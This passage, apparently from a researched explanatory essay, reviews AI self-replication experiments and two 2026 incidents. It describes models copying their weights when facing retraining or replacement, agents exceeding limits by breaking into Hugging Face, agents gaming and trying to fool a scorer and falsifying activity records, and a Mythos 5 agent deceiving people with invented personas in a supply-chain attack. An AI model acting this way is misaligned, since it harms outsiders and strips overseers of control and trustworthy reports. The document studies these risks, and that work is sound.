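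To copy itself, Claude would need its own weights, which Anthropic protects. Training a substitute would also be difficult. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) used samples of a small language model's output to train a successor. This took billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) and days of processor time, and transferred only part of the original model's knowledge. Hintze concludes that this method is not yet technically or economically feasible for a large model.

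### Copies that make copies

A copy matters more if it can also copy itself. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) included a task in RepliBench that required an agent to spread across several machines and create a copy that could do the same.

Air and colleagues tested in two ways whether a copy could go on to copy itself. In the first, they saved the state of a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had installed a copy, then started a new run from there against a different target. Success fell from 19 per cent on the first target to 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. The model took control of the later targets more than 90 per cent of the time, against 64 per cent for the first, so the fall came from failures during copying. Multiplying the three success rates, as in the previous section, gives about one chance in a thousand of completing all three hops with a single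 try at each.

In the second test, the researchers rented four machines on three continents and started Qwen3.6-27B on the first with one instruction. The model broke into the second machine, copied itself there and started the copy, which did the same on the third machine. The copy on the third machine then did the same on the fourth. The three transfers took 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, with no human help. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy was still running.

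This chain shows that the whole sequence is possible with a model anyone can download, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often it would happen. If Qwen3.6-27B kept its 33 per cent success rate at every hop, about one attempt in 27 would get through all three. With a better model that succeeded 81 per cent of the time at each hop, more than half would.

### Smaller models and household devices

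The models that Palisade tested are no longer the newest, and some later work has turned to smaller hardware. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, researchers at Anthropic, considered whether an agent could spread across cheap internet-connected devices in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They said that small models might be months away from doing this.

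The researchers tested the parts separately. A model with 9 billion parameters got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The researchers also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 television boxes costing about $55 each, where it produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a reply of a thousand tokens, perhaps two pages, takes 43 minutes. An agent this slow could hardly keep up with the work of an active intruder, and Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to take days to double.

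To test whether models could copy themselves, Zhou and Freeman built a closed network of eight simulated devices. Of the open-weight models they tried, only GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that smaller models could do individual steps but not combine them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

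The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists the limitations Zhou and Freeman gave for their result. The simulated devices required no login, so the result is an upper bound on success in the real world. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes them as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

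Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system project, thought even this was too generous. He objected that the researchers' software launched the agents, that the researchers instructed them to spread, and that the devices were left open. His complaint about the instructions is misplaced, because a capability test has to ask for the behaviour it measures. But he was right that the experiment did not demonstrate what its headline claimed. As with Claude and Qwen, the model with the skill to spread was different from the one that ended up on the new machines. To replicate itself across household devices, a model would have to be capable enough to manage the whole process and small enough to run on the devices it finds. No model in these experiments met both requirements on household devices, though Qwen3.6-27B already did on servers with data-centre processors.

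### A working copy and a lasting one

Researchers in the Fudan and Palisade experiments counted a copy as successful as soon as it responded. They did not require it to still be running the next day, and nobody was trying to find it. An agent that breaks into a machine avoids the rent it would otherwise have to pay to keep a copy running, but the machine's owner can remove the copy and has good reason to. Running a large model ties up expensive processors that the owner may well want to use for something else.

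Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warned in the press that a rogue AI might soon be able to copy itself to thousands of computers, and that no one could then shut it down. His group's experiment suggests that copying a model is no longer much of an obstacle, but it gives little support to the claim that a model could spread to thousands of computers. The chain covered three target machines that the researchers had prepared, each with the right hardware and a flaw the agent could find. Hintze judges that current models are so large that their attempts to spread covertly would be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms may change this.

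A separate question is whether a population of copies would adapt to people's attempts to remove it. Segerie, as discussed in the previous section, argues that selection would favour copies that were good at preserving themselves. Hintze points out that selection needs inherited differences, and that a copied weights file is identical to the original. Copies could still differ in their instructions, memory and software, and pass those differences on. In Zhou and Freeman's experiments, small models became better at setting up later copies when earlier ones could pass on what they had learned. Their success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent. This was a form of adaptation, but the models were improving at a set-up task, and the experiments did not test whether copies could survive attempts to remove them.

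### Whether models copy themselves unasked

All the results described so far come from agents that researchers had told to copy themselves or install a model. The evidence on what agents do without that instruction is older and harder to interpret. According to Air and colleagues, Alexander Meinke and colleagues found in 2024 that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning that they would be replaced. Air and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues, in which Claude 3 Opus was trained on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. In a controlled evaluation, it then copied out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the comparison condition. This wide gap suggests that the model was responding to a particular situation more than acting on a standing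 wish to escape. Both studies tested models that are now old, and their percentages should not be applied to current ones.

In one case, Pan and colleagues told a system to analyse an upgrade notice and keep itself and its ongoing processes running through the upgrade. According to the notice, the old version would be shut down permanently, and the system copied itself to another machine. The researchers had not mentioned replication in the instruction, but copying was a fairly direct way to follow it. One case also cannot show how common this behaviour is.

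In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, the largest study of models copying themselves, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models, with ten trials of each in two situations. They reported that over half showed a pronounced tendency towards "uncontrolled self-replication". The agents ran as services on a cluster, a group of computers that administrators manage together. In the first situation, requests were piling up and the agent had to restore its service to a healthy state. In the second, an automatic process was removing copies of the service, and the agent had to keep it available.

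In both situations, starting more copies is a normal way for human administrators to do the job, so "uncontrolled" meant making more copies than the task required. Air and colleagues describe the finding as over half of the models attempting to replicate, but nearly all of them made copies in the first situation, and the study tested whether they made too many. The closed models ran on servers outside the cluster, so their copies did not include weights. All the copies stayed inside a system whose administrator could delete them.

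Under heavy load, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both copied themselves in every trial, but Claude never made too many copies and Qwen always did. When an automatic process was removing copies, Claude made too many in nine trials out of ten and Qwen in none. How often each model made too many copies depended on its task, and a single figure for its propensity to replicate would hide this.

Zhang and colleagues also suggest that letting a model reason before acting reduces the risk, but their evidence is mixed. In the first situation, Qwen3-32B made too many copies in 80 per cent of trials with reasoning and 100 per cent without it, a difference of two trials. In the second, it did so in 70 per cent with reasoning and 40 per cent without. The paper gives the reasoning version the lower risk score in the second situation, 0.70 against 0.85, but its formula cannot produce a score above 0.70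 from a 40 per cent rate, so the two scores appear to have been swapped.

The most useful trials for an operator may be those in which the researchers told the agent to fix the overload but forbade it to use any of the cluster's resources. These instructions conflicted, much as the instructions in the shutdown tests did. OpenAI's o4-mini copied itself in two trials, down from nine without the ban. Threatening to shut it down if it failed raised the count to three, too small a change to show a survival instinct. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself altogether. Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself in all ten trials, with and without the threat, though it never made more copies than the task needed.

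## The OpenAI agents that communicated without permission and entered Hugging Face

These trials all ran on test systems that researchers had built. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing went far beyond their instructions on working systems, including some that belonged to other companies. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found an unsanctioned way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face.

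This is the best-documented case of its kind, because two detailed accounts of it appeared on 26 August 2026. OpenAI published a technical report on its own systems and staff. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

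### From a note in May to an intrusion in July

On 12 May, during training, an agent that needed a file it could not reach for its task left the first note on an internal OpenAI service, asking any other agent to upload the file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began leaving their own. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, partly by using information in the notes. In late June they gained administrator access to the internal service, and on 4 July their heavy use of it caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages.

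On 7 July, OpenAI restarted a set of cybersecurity tests called ExploitGym. Each of its 898 tasks gives an agent software with a known flaw, which the agent must use to find and submit a hidden string of text. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. About 95 per cent of the agents later involved in the intrusion ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate, and never meant to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

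Agents were leaving messages again within about a day. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. By the end of 13 July, the total was over 70,000 messages and files.

The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines, and they copied private code and some private data. A large share of the agents stopped running together at about 01:30 on 12 July, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. The intrusion required an emergency response but did no major damage to Hugging Face or its customers, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

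### Why the agents went to Hugging Face

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July and said the models were looking for the test's solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents already had what they needed to answer, and that the intrusion had a different purpose.

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the prescribed way. ExploitGym's creators estimated that this was true of 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks, and OpenAI found that none of its models had ever given a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. OpenAI's figure may be lower because a model can sometimes get the right answer by a route the test does not allow. Those 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other.

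Within hours of making contact, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without doing the task. They held back from submitting these answers right away because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected an automated scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the prescribed flaw. Over the following days, they worked together mostly on learning how the scorer worked and how to satisfy or deceive it, and they searched Hugging Face for clues.

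OpenAI's scorer made no such check. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first night and received full marks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that everything that followed brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

The evidence for this motive comes from the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before acting. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the intrusion during its busiest period. An agent could have several reasons:

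| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main reason in about 60 per cent of cases, and solutions or earlier records in about 30 per cent. OpenAI's July explanation was therefore more incomplete than wrong. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely. They also note that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want earlier records to see how the scorer had treated them.

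Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, calls the intrusion "an elaborate cover up". That is fair if it means that the agents were hiding their cheating from a scoring program. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to hide from people.

### Whether independence was a goal

Neither report records any attempt to host a model outside OpenAI. Agents ran commands and stored files on other companies' machines, but the models stayed on hardware OpenAI controlled. In Sourbut's terms, the agents broke out and broke in but did not make a full escape.

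All eleven of the agents that had done most to coordinate the intrusion stopped early on 12 July, along with others, and activity fell sharply. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the runs, though they do not know which. None of the access the agents had gained at Hugging Face could keep them running, which shows how dependent they still were.

The absence of a reported hosting attempt is limited evidence that none occurred. Wijk and colleagues ran twelve searches across the full set of transcripts for behaviour such as deceiving humans, attacking other targets and helping other agents. None looked specifically for attempts to copy weights or run a model elsewhere. One looked for large joint projects, so it would probably have found a big effort of that kind, but it might have missed a single agent's brief attempt. Their records also cover little outside 7 to 13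 July. OpenAI's is the only account of the following week, when agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters.

The agents' behaviour also partly matches Omohundro's argument about convergent instrumental goals. Two-thirds of the 100 agents showed a general interest in infrastructure or login details, although OpenAI had given them only a test question. This is close to what he predicted about resources. The behaviour matched his prediction about self-preservation much less closely. Some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, and one with a very large budget left reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that giving up the run therefore made sense. This fits Gallow's and Thorstad's point that survival is not always worth pursuing.

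However, a project could outlast the agents working on it. The agent that started the main board was running low on budget, so it gave its notes to another agent that had appeared with the same task and a much larger budget. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access to an OpenAI service. No agent had copied itself, but stopping an agent did not necessarily stop its work, because a later agent could find the notes and resume it.

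### What communication added

The most obvious benefit was that all the agents could use what one of them discovered. When one agent first found a way to get data out of Hugging Face's servers, hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to build on it. Of 533 agents that had been using the board beforehand, over 90 per cent took part in the intrusion, some perhaps only briefly.

Agents also divided the work. The agent that had inherited the notes and named itself PHASEONE[big] sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Other agents passed on parts of these assignments, and in a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that could be traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Agents developed conventions for claiming a job, asking others to wait and objecting to a plan, but these did not always work. One agent invited objections to a risky proposal, waited about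 40 seconds, and went ahead when nobody answered. Others complained that their requests to pause had no effect.

Communication let the agents learn from some experiments that would have been useless to an agent working alone. An agent that crashes its own run learns nothing from the crash, and one that submits its answer stops before it can see how the scorer reacts, but other agents who are watching can learn from both. PHASEONE[big] assigned some agents to recruit volunteers for these experiments, preferably ones with little budget left. One recruiter pressed a hesitant agent by reminding it that it had promised to take part and arguing that the result would save hundreds of others.

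Many volunteers had already concluded that the scorer would fail them, so they had little to lose, and "sacrifice" is too strong a word for most of these cases. But some agents did extra work for others with no apparent benefit to their own tasks, and the investigators noticed no agent exploiting the others' work. One OpenAI researcher suggested that training in collaboration might explain this. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate this explanation because training was outside their remit.

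The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their own activity records in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined.

Messages from other agents changed what an agent was willing to do. OpenAI describes one agent that had reasoned it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure. Another agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Many agents noted in their reasoning that the intrusion was outside their task, and a few refused to join. Agents could also restrain each other. When one proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another objected that this would be manipulating a real person, and the email was never sent. Agents hardly ever considered telling a human what was happening. A search for cases found between three and six agents that did, and none of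 them acted on the idea.

In *Import AI 471*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, takes this as a sign that AI systems may coordinate both better and much faster than people (Clark, 2026). The agents' speed is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how well they coordinated, since over a thousand of them spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist and had not found a general way to do so by 13 July. They also had an advantage over human strangers, because nearly all were instances of the same model working on similar problems, and they often understood messages that look cryptic to an outsider.

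OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes that they generalised from this to improvised channels when the tool was missing. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly flat, but serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply. The research model had also been in training while the earlier notes were in place. Erasing those notes on 6 July therefore did not remove the tendency to write them.

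### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI had several chances to notice before Hugging Face did.

| Date | What came to light | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Did not mount a wider response |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the tests need not stop |
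| 5 July | After the outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the internal service | Rebuilt the service, revoked access and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an AI agent | Asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | Began stopping the tests, found the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed it on 21 July |

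By 27 June, the responders had worked out that test agents were using the service as a message board. Yet OpenAI says the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the board or what it meant. They treated the incident as a compromised service, repaired it competently, and let the agents back in two days later. The repair closed the routes they knew about, but agents found others.

Even the successful alert was partly luck, because it concerned activity inside OpenAI that had played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. Responders connected the two because they found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these after its own investigation. It had detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing whose it was, and in its notice of 16 July, which Willison quotes, it said the model behind the attack was "still not known".

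OpenAI owned the hardware, held the weights and could have ended the runs on any of these dates, but it did not understand what the agents were doing. It was already monitoring the chains of thought of many other agents, and those monitors might have helped it understand, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. However, it had first improved them using examples of the behaviour in this incident, so their success here is weak evidence of how they would handle unfamiliar behaviour.

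### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. OpenAI defined the period they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The agreement did not cover how well the safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from omissions they point out. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

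Their data seem good for the week they covered. On the earlier visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated held roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity in the intrusion. They reported this gap, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied about 1,200 more transcripts, some of which they already had. They then picked 100 messages at random and could match 99 to an agent in the collection.

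Interpreting the transcripts is a bigger problem. Many ran to millions of tokens, far too much for three people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to search and summarise them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the incident. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code. The investigators saw no sign that their AI analysts were lying to them, but are not confident they would have noticed.

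Some findings are better supported than others. The number of messages, the order of events and the access that agents gained are based on records that people could check, partly against OpenAI's and Hugging Face's accounts. Descriptions of the agents as generous or impressively organised depend more on anecdotes that an AI system chose, and Wijk and colleagues warn that these may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

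OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini points out. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the prescribed flaw and would fail if it did anything else.

### A major warning or a misleading word

Cotra had expected to find that a few agents had broken out separately. After the investigation she wrote, in a personal capacity, that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating seen six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She later wrote that another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness might lead agents to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company. She thinks leading models will probably be capable of this within about six months. A takeover could follow later, she wrote, if the hidden agents drew in newer models while the company handed them more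 and more of its work. She adds that these agents made little effort to hide from people, so the next warning may be much harder to see.

OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot". Platformer reports that the investigators' findings renewed the debate over whether lawmakers should look for ways to slow development of the most advanced models.

Others object to describing the agents as "rogue". The phrase "went rogue", used in Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026), soon became standard, though OpenAI's own post of 21 July does not contain the word "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the term an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines and hides important issues. It argues that software OpenAI had set to pass a test went to absurd lengths to pass it. OpenAI similarly attributes the incident mainly to reward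 hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its trainers did not intend, combined with impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents.

One of OpenAI's follow-up experiments supports the task-driven explanation. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the harness and instructions that its customers' agents normally have, the models' tendency to compromise other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. The result is preliminary, but such a large effect from a change of setting would be hard to explain if the models had a fixed goal of escaping.

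Cotra's "halfway" is an impression that can't be checked against any scale. Her prediction about hidden deployments is more specific. Agents that could gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster had some of the ability that a hidden deployment would need, but they showed little of the motive. Fooling a scorer matters only until the test ends, whereas staying hidden from a company for months requires an aim that lasts that long.

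The task-driven account is right about motive, but it should not reassure operators much. The agents disobeyed instructions that limited them to one flaw in one program, and many recorded in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. They went there because they had been given tasks that could not be done, not because they had an unusual goal. Operators often set such tasks by accident. For example, the first note on the board, dated 12 May, was a request for a missing file.

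## The British test in which an agent tried to deceive and enlist people

In the Hugging Face incident, one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset, another objected, and neither sent the email. About two weeks later, an agent in a British government test wrote to strangers. It invented people, argued with a student who had caught it, and pressed a volunteer programmer to accept harmful code.

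### What people can do for an agent

People control most of what an agent needs, so most proposed routes to independence include a person who helps. A helper can approve a change to a program, pay a bill from their own account, vouch for a customer's identity or plug in a machine. Software has particular trouble with the last two because it has no identity documents and can't physically handle equipment. Someone willing to host a model at home would supply the money, the computer and the installation, but could still switch it off.

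How long an agent can rely on a helper depends on why the person is helping. A hired worker works for pay, may not know that the customer is software, and stops when the payments stop. A deceived person has a false belief about who is asking or what the request will do, and usually stops after learning the truth. A sympathetic person knows that an AI system is asking and wants to help anyway, so telling them the truth may not stop them. These motives can overlap, and in the best-known early example the helper was both hired and deceived.

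### The worker hired in 2023

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals tested whether early versions could gather resources and copy themselves. In one exercise the model had to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes how the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether the customer was a robot. The researchers had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should not reveal what it was and make up an excuse instead. It gave the worker an excuse, and the worker solved the puzzle.

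The model had a good deal of help in this exercise, though people often retell it as the story of an AI that hired a human by itself. The model couldn't operate a web browser, so a researcher carried out its actions and passed on its messages. A researcher had also suggested using TaskRabbit, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that year. The model made up the lie without being asked to. The exercise is now mainly of historical interest. In the British test three years later, the agent chose its own targets and set up its own accounts.

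### The attempt on a volunteer's software

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which also built the RepliBench tests, was measuring how well agents could attack computer networks. It asked them to find a protected piece of data inside two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models and identifies 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. These actions occurred in ten runs, nine of them with Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

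| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore went out of bounds in about one run in five. The other five models stayed in bounds in every run, but they averaged fewer than nine runs each, so this is weak evidence that they always would.

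In the most serious case, the agent tried to put malicious code into the software of a real developer who had no connection with the test. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent found a web domain in the practice network's records that also appeared in the developer's email address, and wrongly concluded that the developer's software would lead it to its target. The developer maintained small open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to, and the agent proposed a change with malicious code hidden in it. If a maintainer accepts such a change, it can reach everyone who installs the program. Security specialists call this a supply-chain attack.

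The agent invented several people to get the change accepted. It also wrote to the maintainer and another developer, and planted hidden instructions for programmers' AI assistants.

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to improve his portfolio when he noticed the malicious code, according to a Reuters report reprinted by Carrier Management (2026). He posted a public warning. The agent denied the accusation, then used a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to support its denial. Demir said the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, to check it. Both checks confirmed his suspicion, and the maintainer rejected the change.

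After Demir exposed the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity, according to AISI. The timeline that Willison reproduces from the technical report covers 34.5 hours.

An agent also tried to enlist other agents by leaving public messages in which it offered to cooperate with any working on the same challenge and explained how to reuse the accounts it had made. Later agents found and used these accounts. This unsanctioned channel was on a public website, unlike the ones at OpenAI, but it also let one agent's work outlast its run.

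ABC News' *AI models used fake identities to trick humans in cyberattack* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol also tried to trick people. AISI's summary attributes the campaign against the maintainer to Mythos 5 alone and does not describe Sol's two actions in detail.

In Sourbut's terms, this was an attempt to break in. The agents did not need to break out, because AISI had given them internet access, and AISI found no attempt to leave its sandbox or attack its systems. The agent sought a person's approval for a piece of code to help it finish a test. It did not ask anyone to host it or pay for it.

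### Who noticed, and what stopped it

Demir's warning protected the program's users but could not stop the agent. He thought he was arguing with a human hacker. He learned that it was an AI agent, and who was running it, only when AISI contacted him.

AISI discovered the activity separately on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and says such monitoring might have caught the behaviour sooner.

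The operator responded quickly and had complete control of the agent's surroundings. But the response still depended on the agent doing something unusual enough to be detected by a system that was monitoring for other things. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said this case and those at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all lacked monitoring. "You just don't test without monitoring," he said.

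Ordinary caution limited the damage. The maintainer did not accept a stranger's code merely because another stranger recommended it, and Demir opened the code in an environment built to contain it. The containment mattered because, according to Willison's description of a diagram in the technical report, the agent briefly had access to this environment while somebody was testing the code. GitHub, which hosted the project, also suspended one of the agents' accounts during the tests, and an agent appealed the suspension.

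AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It also said that in several cases human vigilance had only narrowly prevented harm, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent. That assessment seems fair, because the maintainer might have looked at the change when no student needed material for his CV.

### How much the test conditions explain

AISI attached several caveats to its findings. It had deliberately allowed internet access so agents could download the tools they needed. Anthropic and OpenAI had let it switch off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Nobody had told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to leave outside systems alone. In some runs, AISI had accidentally given agents the instructions for the easier network while they worked on the harder one, so the task appeared to have no solution within its limits.

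Each of these makes the behaviour less surprising, and Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the first two. The misconfiguration also fits the pattern at OpenAI, where most of the trouble came from agents with impossible tasks. But it can't be the whole explanation, because AISI found that some agents went out of bounds even with the right instructions.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, who read the published prompt, argues in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models "didn't break any rules" but found loopholes in them, like a genie granting a wish too literally. Melanie Mitchell emphasises the human decisions that made the incident possible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, agrees that AISI should have had purpose-built monitoring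 from the start. But he thinks it significant that similar behaviour has appeared at several companies, though all of them have a strong commercial interest in getting rid of it.

Mitchell and Schneier are right that the humans had not forbidden this behaviour, but an operator can't list every prohibition in advance. Few employers, for example, tell a new accountant not to invent a colleague to win an argument. AISI says that such instructions had not previously seemed necessary for models with alignment training. That training is meant to make a model respect limits that its instructions leave unstated, but it did not reliably do so in this test. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself called the behaviour severe.

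### Whether the agent thought the people were real

In August, AISI said it could not tell to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. In its reasoning, the agent sometimes treated the outside world as real and sometimes as part of the test, and it called the people it was targeting "personas". If it believed they were characters in an exercise, its conduct resulted from a factual mistake that better information should have corrected.

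AISI researchers tested that idea in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the harmful code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let Mythos 5 continue, in a simulation with no internet connection, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

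With about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it attacked in every run. When the researchers then added a section to the summary explicitly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

That last result supports both sides of the argument about loopholes. A plain prohibition worked far better than any amount of evidence, cutting the rate from 100 per cent to 12. This suggests that clearer instructions would have prevented much of the trouble in July. But Schneier's genie exploits gaps in the wording, and the three runs that broke the prohibition had no such gap to exploit. Operators would normally put a prohibition in the main instructions, where an agent might follow it more reliably than in a summary, so 12 per cent may overstate the rate in ordinary use.

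Järviniemi and colleagues also looked at the reasons Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated. One common argument was that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers use these assistants too, so the file did not show whether the maintainer was a person or an AI. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model they tested, and every one they found favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was not real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to finish the task.

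The errors may all point the same way for a more innocent reason. Cybersecurity exercises are usually simulated, so a model that has met many of them might start with a strong expectation that any new task is simulated too. That would account for the bad arguments, but not for the difference between the model's answers and its actions. Given the same summary, it answered when asked that the attack would harm a real person, but carried out the attack when left to work. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

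Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The researchers then built 100 other simulated scenarios and ran eight models through them. Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The remaining four did so in 1 per cent or less, and three of those were Anthropic models newer than Mythos 5.

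This looks like progress, but the newer Anthropic models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the improvement is real or comes from this suspicion. GPT-6 Astra's figure may be too high, because in 89 per cent of its runs it stated, correctly, that the results it was getting were fabricated, and it may have attacked more freely than it would have on the real internet.

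The models also differed in why they stopped. Opus 5 and most of the others mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly reported practical obstacles. In one run a CAPTCHA stopped Mythos 5 from opening an account, the same kind of obstacle that had led to the hiring of a worker in 2023. Such obstacles protect people only until a model can get round them, so GPT-5.5's rate of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5's rate of 1 per cent.

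### Persuasion and willingness to help

The agent failed to persuade the maintainer, but its methods were crude and one failure is a small sample. Experiments have shown that a conversation with a chatbot can shift people's opinions, so a more skilful agent might do better. A chatbot might also try to persuade its users gradually, without their noticing.

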